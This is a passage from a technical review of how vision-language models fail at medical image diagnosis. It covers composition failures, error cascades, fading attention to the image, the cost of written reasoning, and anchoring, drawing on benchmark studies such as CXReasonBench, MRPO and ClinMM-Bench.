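The simplest repair is to split the work between two calls. Wang, Dong and colleagues passed each model's reading of the chart, as text, to a second call that solved the problem. This raised accuracy by 11.6 to 25 percentage points without any training, and Qwen3.5 went from 65.6% to 90.6%. With a "state-first" prompt that still had it output only the final answer, Qwen3.5 reached 66.7%, so the benefit seems to depend on writing the values out.

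An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave four open models facts such as "Bob is curious" as text, speech or a simple diagram, along with a written rule such as "Curious people are purple". The models recognised the facts reliably and reasoned well from text, but did worse when they had to recognise and reason in one step. Prompting them to recognise the facts first and then reason largely restored their performance.

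Wang, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to write the values before the answer, which repaired 90.2% to 99.6% of the composition failures on charts. Much of this improvement came from the training itself, since fine-tuning models on the same questions to write only the answer repaired 58.5% to 82.5%. Writing the values first added between 17 and 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

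The values had to come before the answer to help much. A meaningless placeholder in front of the answer gave almost no benefit. Values written after the answer gave little, as expected, because a model can't use text it has not yet written. The mammography models that Nam and colleagues tested answered first, so their explanations could not have helped them in this way.

Writing the correct values first did not always lead to a correct answer. On problems that combined three chart values, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 got 68% right when it wrote the values first and 84% when it also wrote out the calculation. In one example, it wrote all three values correctly and then gave the wrong result. Of the chart results, this is the most similar to GPT-5's chest X-ray case. Conversely, between 2.7% and 6.3% of the correct answers on the two-value charts came with a wrong value.

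Most of these questions came from templates, and the models were instructed not to show their work in the combined task. A smaller experiment used 443 chart questions written by people and allowed intermediate calculations in the answer. It is a better guide to medical models, which usually do show their work. Qwen2.5 failed the combined task on 20 of the 201 questions for which it had done both the reading and the solving correctly, and Molmo failed on 11 of 91, about one in ten each. Composition failures therefore still occur when models may reason in writing, but less often.

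Written reasoning can also lower accuracy. On the full set of 2,500 ordinary chart questions, Qwen3.5 scored 86.7% with short answers, 78.6% with a step-by-step prompt and 75.1% in its built-in thinking mode. Another prompt, with instructions to read the relevant values and then calculate, corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 correct ones wrong.

The researchers' solution, Parallax, obtains a short answer and a reasoned one. If the two differ, a trained selector chooses between them using the chart but not the reasoning. Parallax corrected 125 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, for an accuracy of 91.4%. Giving the selector the reasoning as well did not help.

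### The same detail alone and in a full caption

A second study, *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026), finds much smaller losses. It tests whether models that recognise a detail by itself also recognise it within a longer description. For a photograph of a living room, a model might compare "There is a sofa in the image" with "There is a chair in the image", then compare two full captions that differ in the same word. Because the wrong word is the same in both tests, any difference in accuracy comes from the surrounding caption.

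The researchers call accuracy on the single details *recognition* and define the integration gap as the fraction of it that is lost in the full caption:

gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions ÷ recognition)

Across 15 models, the average gap ranged from −1% (the full caption helped slightly) to almost 4%. For the four models that generate text, it was below 2%. InternVL3.5-8B, which was tested in both studies, recognised 89.4% of single details and lost only 1.7% of that in full captions, yet it failed 28.7% of the chart questions whose parts it could handle.

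The integration gap is a net loss, so details that a model recognises only with the full caption offset some of those it loses. The chart figure counts only failures, but if we recalculate InternVL's chart result as a net loss, it is still 24%.

The task probably explains most of the difference. A model only has to detect one word that doesn't fit to reject a wrong caption, but adding the values of two bars means producing a number that appears nowhere in the chart. Diagnosis is more like adding the bars, because the image shows depressed diaphragms and the model has to supply the name of the disease.

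Gandhi and colleagues also found that recognising an object became harder as the caption named more objects, while extra attributes or relations had much less effect. A scan with many similar lesions might cause the same difficulty, but the tests used only everyday photographs.

### Measuring the heart on a chest X-ray

Some diagnoses divide into parts almost as neatly as a chart question. To decide whether a heart is enlarged, a radiologist can use the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. On a standard frontal X-ray, a ratio above 0.5 means the heart is enlarged. A heart 15 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide has a ratio of 0.54, so it is enlarged.

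*CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) turns twelve such judgements into chains of questions, with 100 X-rays for each judgement. The first question is whether the patient has the condition. The model then chooses the criterion, picks out the relevant structures on marked copies of the image, selects the range that contains the ratio, and makes a final decision. A program that outlines the organs supplies the reference answers.

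Models rarely completed the whole chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13% and GPT-4.1 8%, and all nine open models scored below 4%. These scores are corrected for the number of attempts, so they are not simple proportions. Many models chose the right criterion but then misread the image, failing to find the structures the criterion refers to.

In the final step, the model has to state the ratio it calculated, and the researchers check it against the range the model chose one step earlier. A model that chooses 0.50–0.52 and then reports 0.55 has contradicted itself. The ratio fell within the chosen range 68% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues think the models were often estimating the ratio visually instead of calculating it, because most were more consistent when the benchmark gave them labelled landmarks and explained the calculation.

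That guided version resembles the solving task. With landmarks, coordinates and the threshold supplied, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 56% of the chains. The guided version included only cases in which a model had answered "I don't know" or rejected the suggested criterion, so the 56% and the 17% come from different selections of cases. The guidance also didn't carry over. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was then given a new X-ray for the same condition, it completed none of the chains.

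*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar chain to heart tracings and uses newer models. On one of its two data sources, GPT-5.2 answered the opening yes-or-no question correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. It completed the whole chain in only 6% of cases, so at most 6 percentage points of its 32% error rate can be composition failures in the strict sense. This limit may be too low, because the chain requires more than a diagnosis does, such as identifying the exact segment of the tracing that shows a finding.

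Another of the benchmark's scores, GT-RDA, appears to measure the diagnosis a model gives once it has the correct findings. GPT-5.2 scored 86% on it, compared with 68% on the opening question, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 92%, compared with 64%. ECG-R1, a model trained on heart tracings, scored 86% on the opening question but only 23% on GT-RDA. It may recognise diseases by their overall pattern without being able to reason from findings, or it may do poorly on a long series of questions.

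### From single images to a diagnosis

Real cases often involve several scans and a history. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedThinkVQA, a benchmark made from Eurorad, a European collection of radiology teaching cases. Each of its 720 test cases has a short history, about eight images and five possible diagnoses. The benchmark divides the work into findings for each image, a summary of the whole case, and a differential diagnosis, in which the model weighs the possible diagnoses against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 57.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 55.3% and GPT-5.2 at 54.9%.

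An expert's written summary of the images raised GPT-5's accuracy by 42 points, from roughly 46% to 88%, and three weaker models gained between 41.5 and 50.5 points. But when the models wrote their own findings or summaries and then used them, accuracy fell. GPT-5 lost 7 to 9.5 points and MedGemma-27B lost 3.5 to 12.5.

This is the reverse of the chart result, where giving a model its own reading as text improved its answers. The likely reason is that writing facts down helps a model combine them only if most of the facts are right. The chart models got both values right in 75% to 90% of cases, but the self-written medical descriptions often left out the side of the body, the exact location or a key pattern. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) likewise attributes the failure of written reasoning on medical images to a "medical perception bottleneck".

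Like the AMBOSS hints, the expert summaries pick out the details that matter, so they probably make the models look better at solving cases than they are. Still, the review of individual steps also suggests that the models struggle mainly with reading images. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of them. They attributed 34 of the 44 to misunderstood images and 10 to reasoning.

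Yao and colleagues describe the main weakness as extracting, aligning and combining evidence across images. Their experiment can't show whether the gain from the expert summary comes from extracting or combining, because the summary supplies correct findings that are already combined. They also tested descriptions of single images, and the full summary beat these by 8 to 15 points. Some of that difference may come from combining the images, but the summaries also give more detail about the location and size of each abnormality.

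*Med-CMR*, another medical benchmark, tests three visual skills and four reasoning skills, but it uses different questions for each, so it can show only averages. In one case, GPT-5 correctly identified an aneurysm pressing on a coronary artery, then added a blockage inside the artery that the image did not show, and chose the wrong answer. *Med-CMR* classifies this as a reasoning error. A matched test would also ask GPT-5 directly whether the image shows a blockage. If GPT-5 said no, the case would look more like a composition failure.

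### A verdict and the answers behind it

The cleanest medical test of whether a conclusion follows from its parts uses no images. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the risk of bias in clinical trials, meaning the risk that flaws in a trial distorted its result. The standard method, from the medical research network Cochrane, has 22 questions in five areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area, and the overall rating is the worst of the five.

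The models answered the detailed questions and also rated each area directly. The researchers applied Cochrane's rules to each model's own answers and compared the result with its direct rating. They call the rate of agreement Logical Fidelity:

LF = (1 / 5N) × Σₙ Σᵢ 1[ŷₙᵢ = yₙᵢ]

N is the number of assessments, n stands for one assessment, and i stands for one of the five areas. The model's direct rating is ŷ, and y is the rating that its answers imply. The bracket equals 1 if the two ratings match and 0 if they don't. The formula measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model can score 100% with wrong answers as long as its ratings follow from them.

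Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6%, GPT-5.1 78.7% and Qwen3 32B, the lowest of ten models, 51.4%. A separate score, the Verification Rate, measures how often the overall rating matches the worst of the five area ratings, and every model scored at least 94% on it. The models could apply this simple rule to the five ratings, but they often failed to derive those ratings from the detailed answers.

Only 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments were consistent from start to finish, which Huang and colleagues call a "catastrophic" compounding of errors. Most of the drop is what we would expect if mismatches in the five areas were independent. Gemini's agreement rates in those areas were 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99%, which multiply to 47%, and all five areas did agree in 47% of assessments. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives 26%, and the actual figure was 28%. The chart models' combined scores, however,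 were well below the product of their scores on the separate parts.

A mismatch also isn't always a contradiction, because the rating from Cochrane's rules is a proposal that a human reviewer may depart from for a stated reason. But the models' departures rarely improved the ratings, and replacing their direct ratings with the ones from the rules raised accuracy by 2% to 24%.

### How close the medical tests come

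None of these medical studies applies the full three-part test. In that test, researchers check whether the same model can read, solve and combine on the same case, and they count the cases where it fails only at combining.

| Study | Reading alone | Solving from correct facts | Both at once | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, heart tracings | Yes, up to the first error | Apparently, through GT-RDA | Yes | A case-by-case match of the three results |
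| Lee and colleagues, chest X-rays | Yes, up to the first error | Partly, in the guided version | Yes | Correct facts for every case |
| Yao and colleagues, several scans | Scored by similarity to expert text | Yes, with an expert summary | Yes | A right-or-wrong score for reading |
| *Med-CMR*, mixed images | Yes | On other questions | No matched version | The same case in all three tasks |
| Huang and colleagues, trial reports | No images | From the model's own answers | Yes | Images and verified facts |

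The chest X-ray data would need the least extra work, because the program behind CXReasonBench already measures the widths of the heart and chest on every X-ray used to test for an enlarged heart. A researcher could ask a model for the ratio of the two widths, then give it the correct ratio as text and ask whether the heart is enlarged. Finally, the researcher could show it the X-ray and ask only whether the heart is enlarged. Over-inflated lungs would be harder to test this way because the benchmark has no agreed measurement for them.

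## How errors spread and image evidence fades along a chain of reasoning

A reasoning trace can go wrong early or late. In an error cascade, an early step is wrong and the later steps build on it, so the trace is coherent but the answer is wrong. The GPT-5 case involving polycystic kidneys was an error cascade. In a late break, the early steps are right but the model draws a conclusion that doesn't fit them, as in the chest X-ray case with over-inflated lungs.

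*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from small open models. Given a photograph of a liver specimen, one model described a spongy surface like lung tissue. It then mistook the pale nodules for air sacs and a central cavity for an airway, and answered "lung". Another model described the outline of a spleen on a CT scan as smooth and curved, but then called its shape "lobulated" (divided into lobes) when the correct answer was "oval".

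### Where the first error falls

Jung and colleagues split each trace into sentences and treated each sentence as a step. For a trace of K steps in which step k is the first invalid one, they define two measures:

- **First Failure Point (FFP)** = k / K
- **Failure Accumulation Rate (FAR)** = invalid steps after the first failure ÷ all steps after the first failure

Suppose a trace has six steps, and steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 are invalid. Its FFP is 2/6, or 0.33. Three of the four steps after the first failure are invalid, so its FAR is 75%.

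The researchers tested two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and InternVL3-8B-Instruct, and two medical ones, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Lingshu-7B. They used only the open-ended questions from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which use radiology images, and PathVQA, which uses pathology images. PathVQA supplies 3,357 of the 4,263 test questions, so the results reflect pathology far more than radiology.

GPT-5-mini judged every step. Its prompt included the image, the correct answer and a reference explanation. A step counted as valid if it agreed with the reference explanation or helped reach the correct answer.

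Wrong answers were more common when the first invalid step came earlier. Wherever that step came, traces with wrong answers had a higher FAR than traces with right answers. Among traces with wrong answers, FAR was highest when the first invalid step came early. Jung and colleagues conclude that early failures trigger a cascade that leads to the wrong answer.

### Why the pattern does not prove a cascade

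Hard questions could produce the same pattern even if no step affected any other. In an invented example, every trace has five steps. Half of the questions are easy, and each step in their traces has a 10% chance of being invalid. The other half are hard, and each step has a 60% chance. Errors within a trace are independent.

Of the traces that fail at step 1, six in seven come from hard questions, so 53% of their later steps are also invalid. Of the traces that first fail at step 4, only about a third come from hard questions, and the one remaining step is invalid 27% of the time. Early failures therefore seem to spread, even though no error in this example causes another. If the model also gets more hard questions wrong, early failures will also correlate with wrong answers.

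The judge's rules strengthen the pattern. Near the end of a trace, a step agrees with the reference only if it approaches the correct diagnosis. Otherwise, it has to contribute to the correct answer to count as valid. If a model is heading for a wrong answer, the judge will therefore mark its steps invalid almost automatically, even if each one follows sensibly from the last.

Some steps marked invalid are not medical errors. The judge automatically rejects repetition and announcements such as "I will identify...". It also rejects a true but general description when the reference includes a specific abnormality. The references have weaknesses too, and one for a slide of a brain tumour contains only the statement that the image "likely shows these features". A medical student who applied the same rules to 355 steps agreed with the judge on 85% of them (kappa 0.71), but this shows only that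 the judge followed the rules.

Better support for the cascade account comes from 300 failed traces that the researchers read themselves. When the first failure fell in the first 40% of a trace, the model had usually assumed the wrong stain or type of image, or named the wrong organ. Failures in the middle were mostly misidentified structures or missed disease. In the last 30%, the model typically hedged or gave the wrong name to something it had described correctly. Naming the wrong organ early could plausibly spoil the rest of a trace. Giving the wrong name at the end can contradict the model's own reasoning, though hedging usually doesn't.

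An early error doesn't always persist. One model had to identify which of two common settings, T1 or T2, had produced an MRI scan. It first interpreted dark areas around the liver as fluid and favoured T2. It then identified the combination of bright fat under the skin and dark fluid, which is typical of T1, and correctly answered T1.

### Training against early errors

Jung and colleagues then developed a training method, MRPO, that penalises early errors more heavily. It builds on GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each question. GRPO gives each answer an advantage A and applies it equally to every token in that answer. A is positive for answers that score above the group's average, and training favours those answers.

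MRPO changes this rule when the final answer is wrong. Tokens in a valid step get +|A|, and tokens in an invalid step k get:

−exp(1 − (k − 1) / (K − 1)) × |A|

For a chain of six steps, the multipliers are 2.72, 2.23, 1.82, 1.49, 1.22 and 1.00, so MRPO penalises an invalid first step about 2.7 times as heavily as an invalid last step. MRPO does not change the advantages when the answer is right.

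The researchers trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 questions. The table shows where the first invalid step occurred, averaged over the four models.

| Training | Early (FFP up to 0.4) | Middle (0.4–0.7) | Late (0.7–1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 29.1% | 12.3% |
| GRPO | 21.6% | 34.1% | 44.3% |
| MRPO | 13.4% | 40.1% | 46.5% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the share of late errors would rise even if the models only made fewer early ones. A higher share doesn't show that late errors became more frequent.

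Early failures fell by 45 points, and ordinary GRPO accounts for 37 of them. GRPO's reward also included the average step score, so the extra weight on early steps can explain only the remaining 8. GPT-5-mini supplied the step scores during training and also judged the results. With other judges, MRPO's advantage over GRPO shrank to 4.7 points (GPT-5.4) and 6.6 points (Claude Haiku 4.5).

Accuracy changed much less than the position of the errors. Averaged over eight test sets, MRPO's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO's and 2.3 to 3.9 points higher than the untrained models'. All four models still got fewer than a third of the questions right. If early failures caused most wrong answers, such a large drop in their share should have raised accuracy more. The models may partly have learned to start with sentences the judge accepts, since correctly naming the type of scan is enough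 to make an early step valid.

Weighting early steps more heavily seems to help in itself. On two of the models, an equal penalty for every invalid step gave average accuracies of 24.2% and 25.2%. A penalty that shrinks steadily to zero at the last step gave 25.2% and 27.7%, even though it is weaker overall, and MRPO's exponential penalty gave 26.8% and 29.1%. The comparison didn't include a scheme that put the most weight on late steps.

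Such a scheme would be the natural one to try against late breaks in the reasoning, which MRPO weights least. If GPT-5's chest X-ray trace had been used in training, MRPO would have reinforced the correct findings and given the smallest penalty to the sentence that departed from them. That might preserve the findings, but it would do little to make the diagnosis follow from them.

The GRPO and MRPO versions of the models disagreed on 2,191 answers, of which GRPO got 1,024 right and MRPO 1,167. On these questions, a trace without invalid steps was a much weaker sign of a right answer after MRPO training than after GRPO training. The judge found no invalid step in 58% of GRPO's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, compared with 55% and 48% for MRPO.

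Jung and colleagues suggest that when a wrong answer follows valid steps, the answer often differs from the reference only in wording. In other cases, the model may have made a real error at the end of the chain, but the published counts don't separate the two.

### Whether the model stops using the image

A long trace may also weaken the model's use of the image. Each time a model computes a new token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model's attention to the image is the total weight on the image tokens, which tends to fall as the text grows because more tokens share the same total. With 256 image tokens, a 50-token question and equal weights, the image would get 84% of the attention at the start and 32% after 500 more tokens. Real weights are far from equal, but the same dilution applies.

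Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, studied three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematical and everyday images. In a sample trace, attention to the image fell almost to zero. To test whether longer reasoning hurt accuracy, they stopped each trace at various points and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, and on two of the four benchmarks it ended more than 2 points below its peak.

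Some traces that ended in a wrong answer had the right one earlier. When the researchers stopped failed traces at four fixed points, 8.8% gave the right answer at the best single point, and 15.4% did so at one or more of the four. A few of these right answers must be lucky guesses, since each trace had four chances.

They also tested whether a model could still check the image late in its reasoning. GPT-5, which was not shown the question, wrote short claims about each image, half of them false. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at different points and asked it whether a claim was true. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell steadily the later it was interrupted, toward the 0.5 expected from guessing.

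So by the end of a trace, the model could hardly confirm a simple visual fact. Fading image evidence may be only part of the reason, because the prompt didn't explain the interruptions, and a model in the middle of a calculation may answer any unrelated question badly. Training that rewarded correct replies to such claims kept the score at about 0.9 throughout the trace, but it used the same kind of task as the test.

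This training gave an average accuracy of 56.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for ordinary GRPO. Rewarding attention to the image instead gave only 51.8%. A model can evidently attend to an image without using it well, so falling attention is weak evidence of a problem. Showing the image again at four points in the trace added about 1.5 points.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, found that attention to the image declined less in traces with correct answers. Those traces also mentioned more details of the image, 20.8 on average against 12.5. Harder questions could again explain both differences. The researchers then trained a model to keep up its attention, mention more visual details and focus on the relevant regions. It beat its untrained version on all seven benchmarks, but training also rewarded correct answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to attention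 alone.

The main contrary evidence comes from deleting the image partway through the reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) confirmed in eight models that attention to the image falls as the trace grows. It then tested removing every image token after 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens of output. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the image after 50 tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 64.6%, but removing it after 200 lowered accuracy only to 71.7%. On HallusionBench, a set of misleading images, removing the image after 50 tokens did not lower the model's accuracy.

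The models seem to extract most of the image information they use early on. Deleting the image later doesn't remove all of that information, because the model keeps the internal values it computed for earlier text while the image was still available. Low attention to the image late in a trace may therefore mean only that the model has already extracted the information it uses.

Deleting the image after 200 tokens has no effect on an answer that has already ended, so the results for late deletion look better than they are. Most answers on HallusionBench seem to have ended by then. Some long traces do still need the image. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles where more of the traces were still running, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 51.6% to 46.0% when the image was deleted at that point.

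### How a correct finding can lose its hold

A finding that a model has written down stays in the text even if the model stops attending to the image. GPT-5's remark about depressed diaphragms was in its trace, so it should still have been available when the model wrote "normal". Fading attention to the image therefore explains why a model fails to correct a misreading, or invents a detail late in a trace, better than it explains why a model ignores a finding it has already written.

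A written finding can still lose influence because it is one phrase among hundreds of tokens. If the sentences after it report nothing abnormal, they may make "normal" a more probable diagnosis. Returning to the image could counteract this, but a model that rarely does so has to rely on the text. This is a plausible explanation for the chest X-ray case, but the experiments on everyday images don't test it.

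With an open model, a researcher could test this directly by measuring the probability of each diagnosis immediately after "over-inflated lungs" and again at the end of the trace. If "normal" became more probable between those points, the later text weakened the finding's influence on the diagnosis. If "normal" was already the most probable answer at the first point, the model never connected the finding to a disease, and the length of the trace had little to do with the error.

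### Written reasoning on medical images

Asking a model to write out its reasoning often lowers its accuracy on medical images. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions with two prompts, one asking for a single word or phrase and the other for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows average accuracy on five medical VQA benchmarks.

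| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs. The two medical models, Lingshu and Hulu-Med, lost the most accuracy. They may have been trained mainly on short answers, in which case part of their loss comes from an unfamiliar format.

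Wu and colleagues trace the errors to the model's first description of the image. When they blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with written reasoning than with direct answers. It also fell further with written reasoning than with direct answers when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. So the written reasoning depended more heavily on the image. These results fit errors spreading from a poor description better than they fit the image's influence fading as the model reasons.

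Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on SLAKE by adding a box around the relevant region and a description written by a stronger model. With both aids, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with written reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% with direct answers. Written reasoning also caught up with direct answers in InternVL3 and Lingshu, but remained almost 11 points behind in Hulu-Med. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal for the first three models, but written reasoning led by at most 0.2 points, so the aids removed its disadvantage in those models without making it useful.

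Incorrect boxes and descriptions sharply reduced accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning. This is stronger evidence that early errors cause later ones than the correlation with the First Failure Point, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves and kept the questions the same. The result doesn't show how often the models' own early errors have this effect.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with more varied material in *M3CoTBench*, a benchmark of 1,079 medical images from 24 types of examination, each with one question. Step-by-step prompting lowered the accuracy of 15 of the 18 models tested. Lingshu-7B lost the most, 7.9 points, which is close to its loss in the table above.

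Three models improved. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Thinking gained 4.5 points, the 30-billion-parameter version gained 3.5, and GPT-4.1 gained 1.3. The Thinking models learned in training to write out their steps, so the instruction to answer directly may have hindered them.

Changes for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were smaller than half a point, or about five questions. The two prompts hardly differed in practice for GPT-5, which often skipped the written steps even when asked for them. It took only 10% longer with the step-by-step prompt, whereas Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B took 94 times as long. GPT-5's result is therefore weak evidence on whether reasoning helps, though more reasoning effort had also barely changed its accuracy on RadLE.

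Jiang and colleagues also read incorrect traces but did not tally the types of error. In one, the model treated a narrow angle at the front of the eye and deposits on the iris as its main evidence, although both were secondary. It diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma and then recommended the wrong treatment. Later steps in such traces tended to justify the early mistake, which made the explanation sound coherent.

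Another trace concerned a blood cell that doctors identify by the granules in its cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus. The model's first description covered the shape of the nucleus but not the granules, so the rest of its reasoning lacked the most important feature. Because the omission came at the start, a long text could not have caused it.

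## When a first impression or the history overrides other evidence

In anchoring, the model forms a mistaken hypothesis, records evidence against it in the trace, and then returns to it. This differs from an error cascade, where the later steps agree with the early mistake.

GPT-5 did this with one of the RadLE images, which showed proximal femoral deficiency, a birth defect in which the upper part of the thigh bone is short or missing. According to Datta and colleagues, GPT-5's trace started from the assumption that both thigh bones were displaced. Partway through, it briefly identified features of the correct diagnosis in one leg, but then it returned to the initial assumption. GPT-5 diagnosed developmental dysplasia of the hip, in which the socket doesn't hold the head of the thigh bone properly.

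This could happen because several sentences about displaced bones make the model more likely to write another, and a brief remark about a deficient thigh bone has to outweigh them.

But GPT-5 might have reached the same diagnosis without a first impression, because hip dysplasia is far more common than proximal femoral deficiency. On chest images of rare disorders, it mostly diagnosed acute conditions such as pneumonia. Datta and colleagues think this is probably because public datasets contain so many of those cases. With an open model, a researcher could test for anchoring by deleting the first hypothesis from the trace and letting the model continue from the features it identified later. If the model still diagnosed hip dysplasia, anchoring would not be the cause.

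A model can be right to keep a hypothesis despite contrary evidence if that evidence is weak. Suppose a model considers dysplasia four times as likely as deficiency, then finds a feature that is ten times as common in deficiency (invented figures). The odds should shift from 4:1 in favour of dysplasia to 10:4 in favour of deficiency, which gives deficiency a probability of 71%. If the model treats the feature as only twice as common in deficiency, it keeps dysplasia at odds of 4:2, or 67%. Anchoring is this kind of underweighting, and a reader can recognise it only by knowing roughly how much the evidence should count.

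Anchoring doesn't always make a model contradict itself. A child can have both a deficient thigh bone and a badly formed hip socket (dysplasia), so GPT-5's diagnosis contradicts its trace only if the trace ruled out dysplasia.

Premature closure, in which a model stops considering alternatives too soon, is harder to spot because the trace may contain no contrary evidence. It can occur even when the model lists alternatives. One RadLE scan showed a Spigelian hernia, which pushes through the abdominal wall beside the long muscle at the front. Gemini 2.5 Pro settled early on an omental infarction, a loss of blood supply to the fatty tissue in front of the bowel. It then considered three alternatives, none of them a hernia, and wrote that it had concluded "with certainty".

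### Cases that unfold over several turns

Anchoring should be easier to observe when evidence arrives in stages, as it does in a hospital. Yang, Xuan and colleagues built a test that works this way, ClinMM-Bench, and described it in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (July 2026). It contains 1,089 cases and 3,760 images from published case reports in eight specialties, and 62% of the cases are from radiology. GPT-4.1 converted each report into a structured case without the diagnosis. The tested model receives the history, examination, laboratory results and images over an average of 5.45 rounds, and must update its diagnosis as it goes.

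Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each diagnosis 0 if wrong, 1 if partly correct and 2 if completely correct. The final score is the average of their scores, so a diagnosis counts as completely correct only if both judges gave it 2. Both judges were also among the 15 models tested, so each graded some of its own answers.

GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort did best, getting 33.88% of diagnoses completely correct. The paper's figures for the eight specialties imply that another 45% were partly correct and 21% were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.65% completely correct, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, got 11.20%. Many of the partly correct answers named a related disease or the right general category.

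The judges' scores don't cover the models' reasoning, so Yang, Xuan and colleagues broke that reasoning into single clinical facts and compared them with the reasoning in the case report. GPT-5 included 60% of the report's facts, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of unsupported facts, at 8.5%. That measure counts any fact without support in the report's reasoning, so it may penalise some true observations. Llama 4 Scout was the most concise, with valid facts making up 43% of its output. A model could do well on all three measures and still draw a conclusion that contradicts its facts.

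The researchers also sorted failed cases into five types. They give one example of each but no counts:

- **Information synthesis failure:** The patient had organizing pneumonia, a lung inflammation, related to smoking. Early scans and cell samples suggested cancer. The lesion later shrank and a biopsy gave further evidence, but the model overlooked both and diagnosed an invasive cancer.
- **Premature closure:** The patient had an onychomatricoma, a benign tumour of the nail. The model suspected a melanoma and kept that diagnosis after a magnified view of the nail, an MRI scan and the pathology results all supported a benign tumour.
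- **Knowledge mapping error:** The model recognised the main signs of tick-borne encephalitis, including antibodies in the spinal fluid, but diagnosed a different inflammation of the brain.
- **Perception error:** The model mistook gas in the colon for gas in the gallbladder.
- **Visual hallucination:** The model reported cysts and part of a tapeworm on a brain scan that showed a malformed blood vessel and bleeding.

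The pneumonia and nail cases both fit the definition of anchoring, even though they fall under different headings. In each, an early suspicion of cancer persisted despite later evidence for something benign. A doctor would also keep cancer in mind until tests ruled it out, because missing it is so dangerous, but in the nail case the suspicion persisted even after the pathology results. The encephalitis case is more like GPT-5's error on the chest X-ray with over-inflated lungs, because the model identified the right findings but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

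If models anchor because they reason too little, versions that reason at greater length should do better. The results are mixed:

| Model | Completely correct with little or no reasoning | Completely correct with more reasoning | Mean score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.7% | 4.0% | 0.551 → 0.509 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.5% | 6.3% | 0.598 → 0.573 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.2% | 9.3% | 0.718 → 0.657 |
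| GPT-5, minimal and medium effort | 27.3% | 33.9% | 1.031 → 1.140 |

The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL scored lower at all three sizes. They also included fewer of the facts in the case reports and made more unsupported claims. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning version did better in four specialties, including emergency medicine and oncology, but worse in radiology, which has the most cases. Yang, Xuan and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning does not guarantee better diagnoses.

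However, GPT-5 gained almost 7 points, and its comparison is cleaner because only the effort setting changed, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL are separately trained models. On RadLE, more effort had added just one point to GPT-5's accuracy, perhaps because a single image without a history offers less to reason about than a case with five rounds of evidence.

### The same questions asked separately, together and in sequence

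A model's own earlier answers are part of its input, so they might anchor it too. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of asking multiple-choice questions about 487 medical images. The questions progress from the type of scan to the body part, organ, lesion and diagnosis. The researchers asked them separately, all together in one prompt, or in sequence with the model's previous answers included each time. The table shows accuracy on the diagnosis.

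| Model | Separately | In sequence | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36% | 37% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 30% | 38% |
| Grok-3 | 33% | 18% | 35% |

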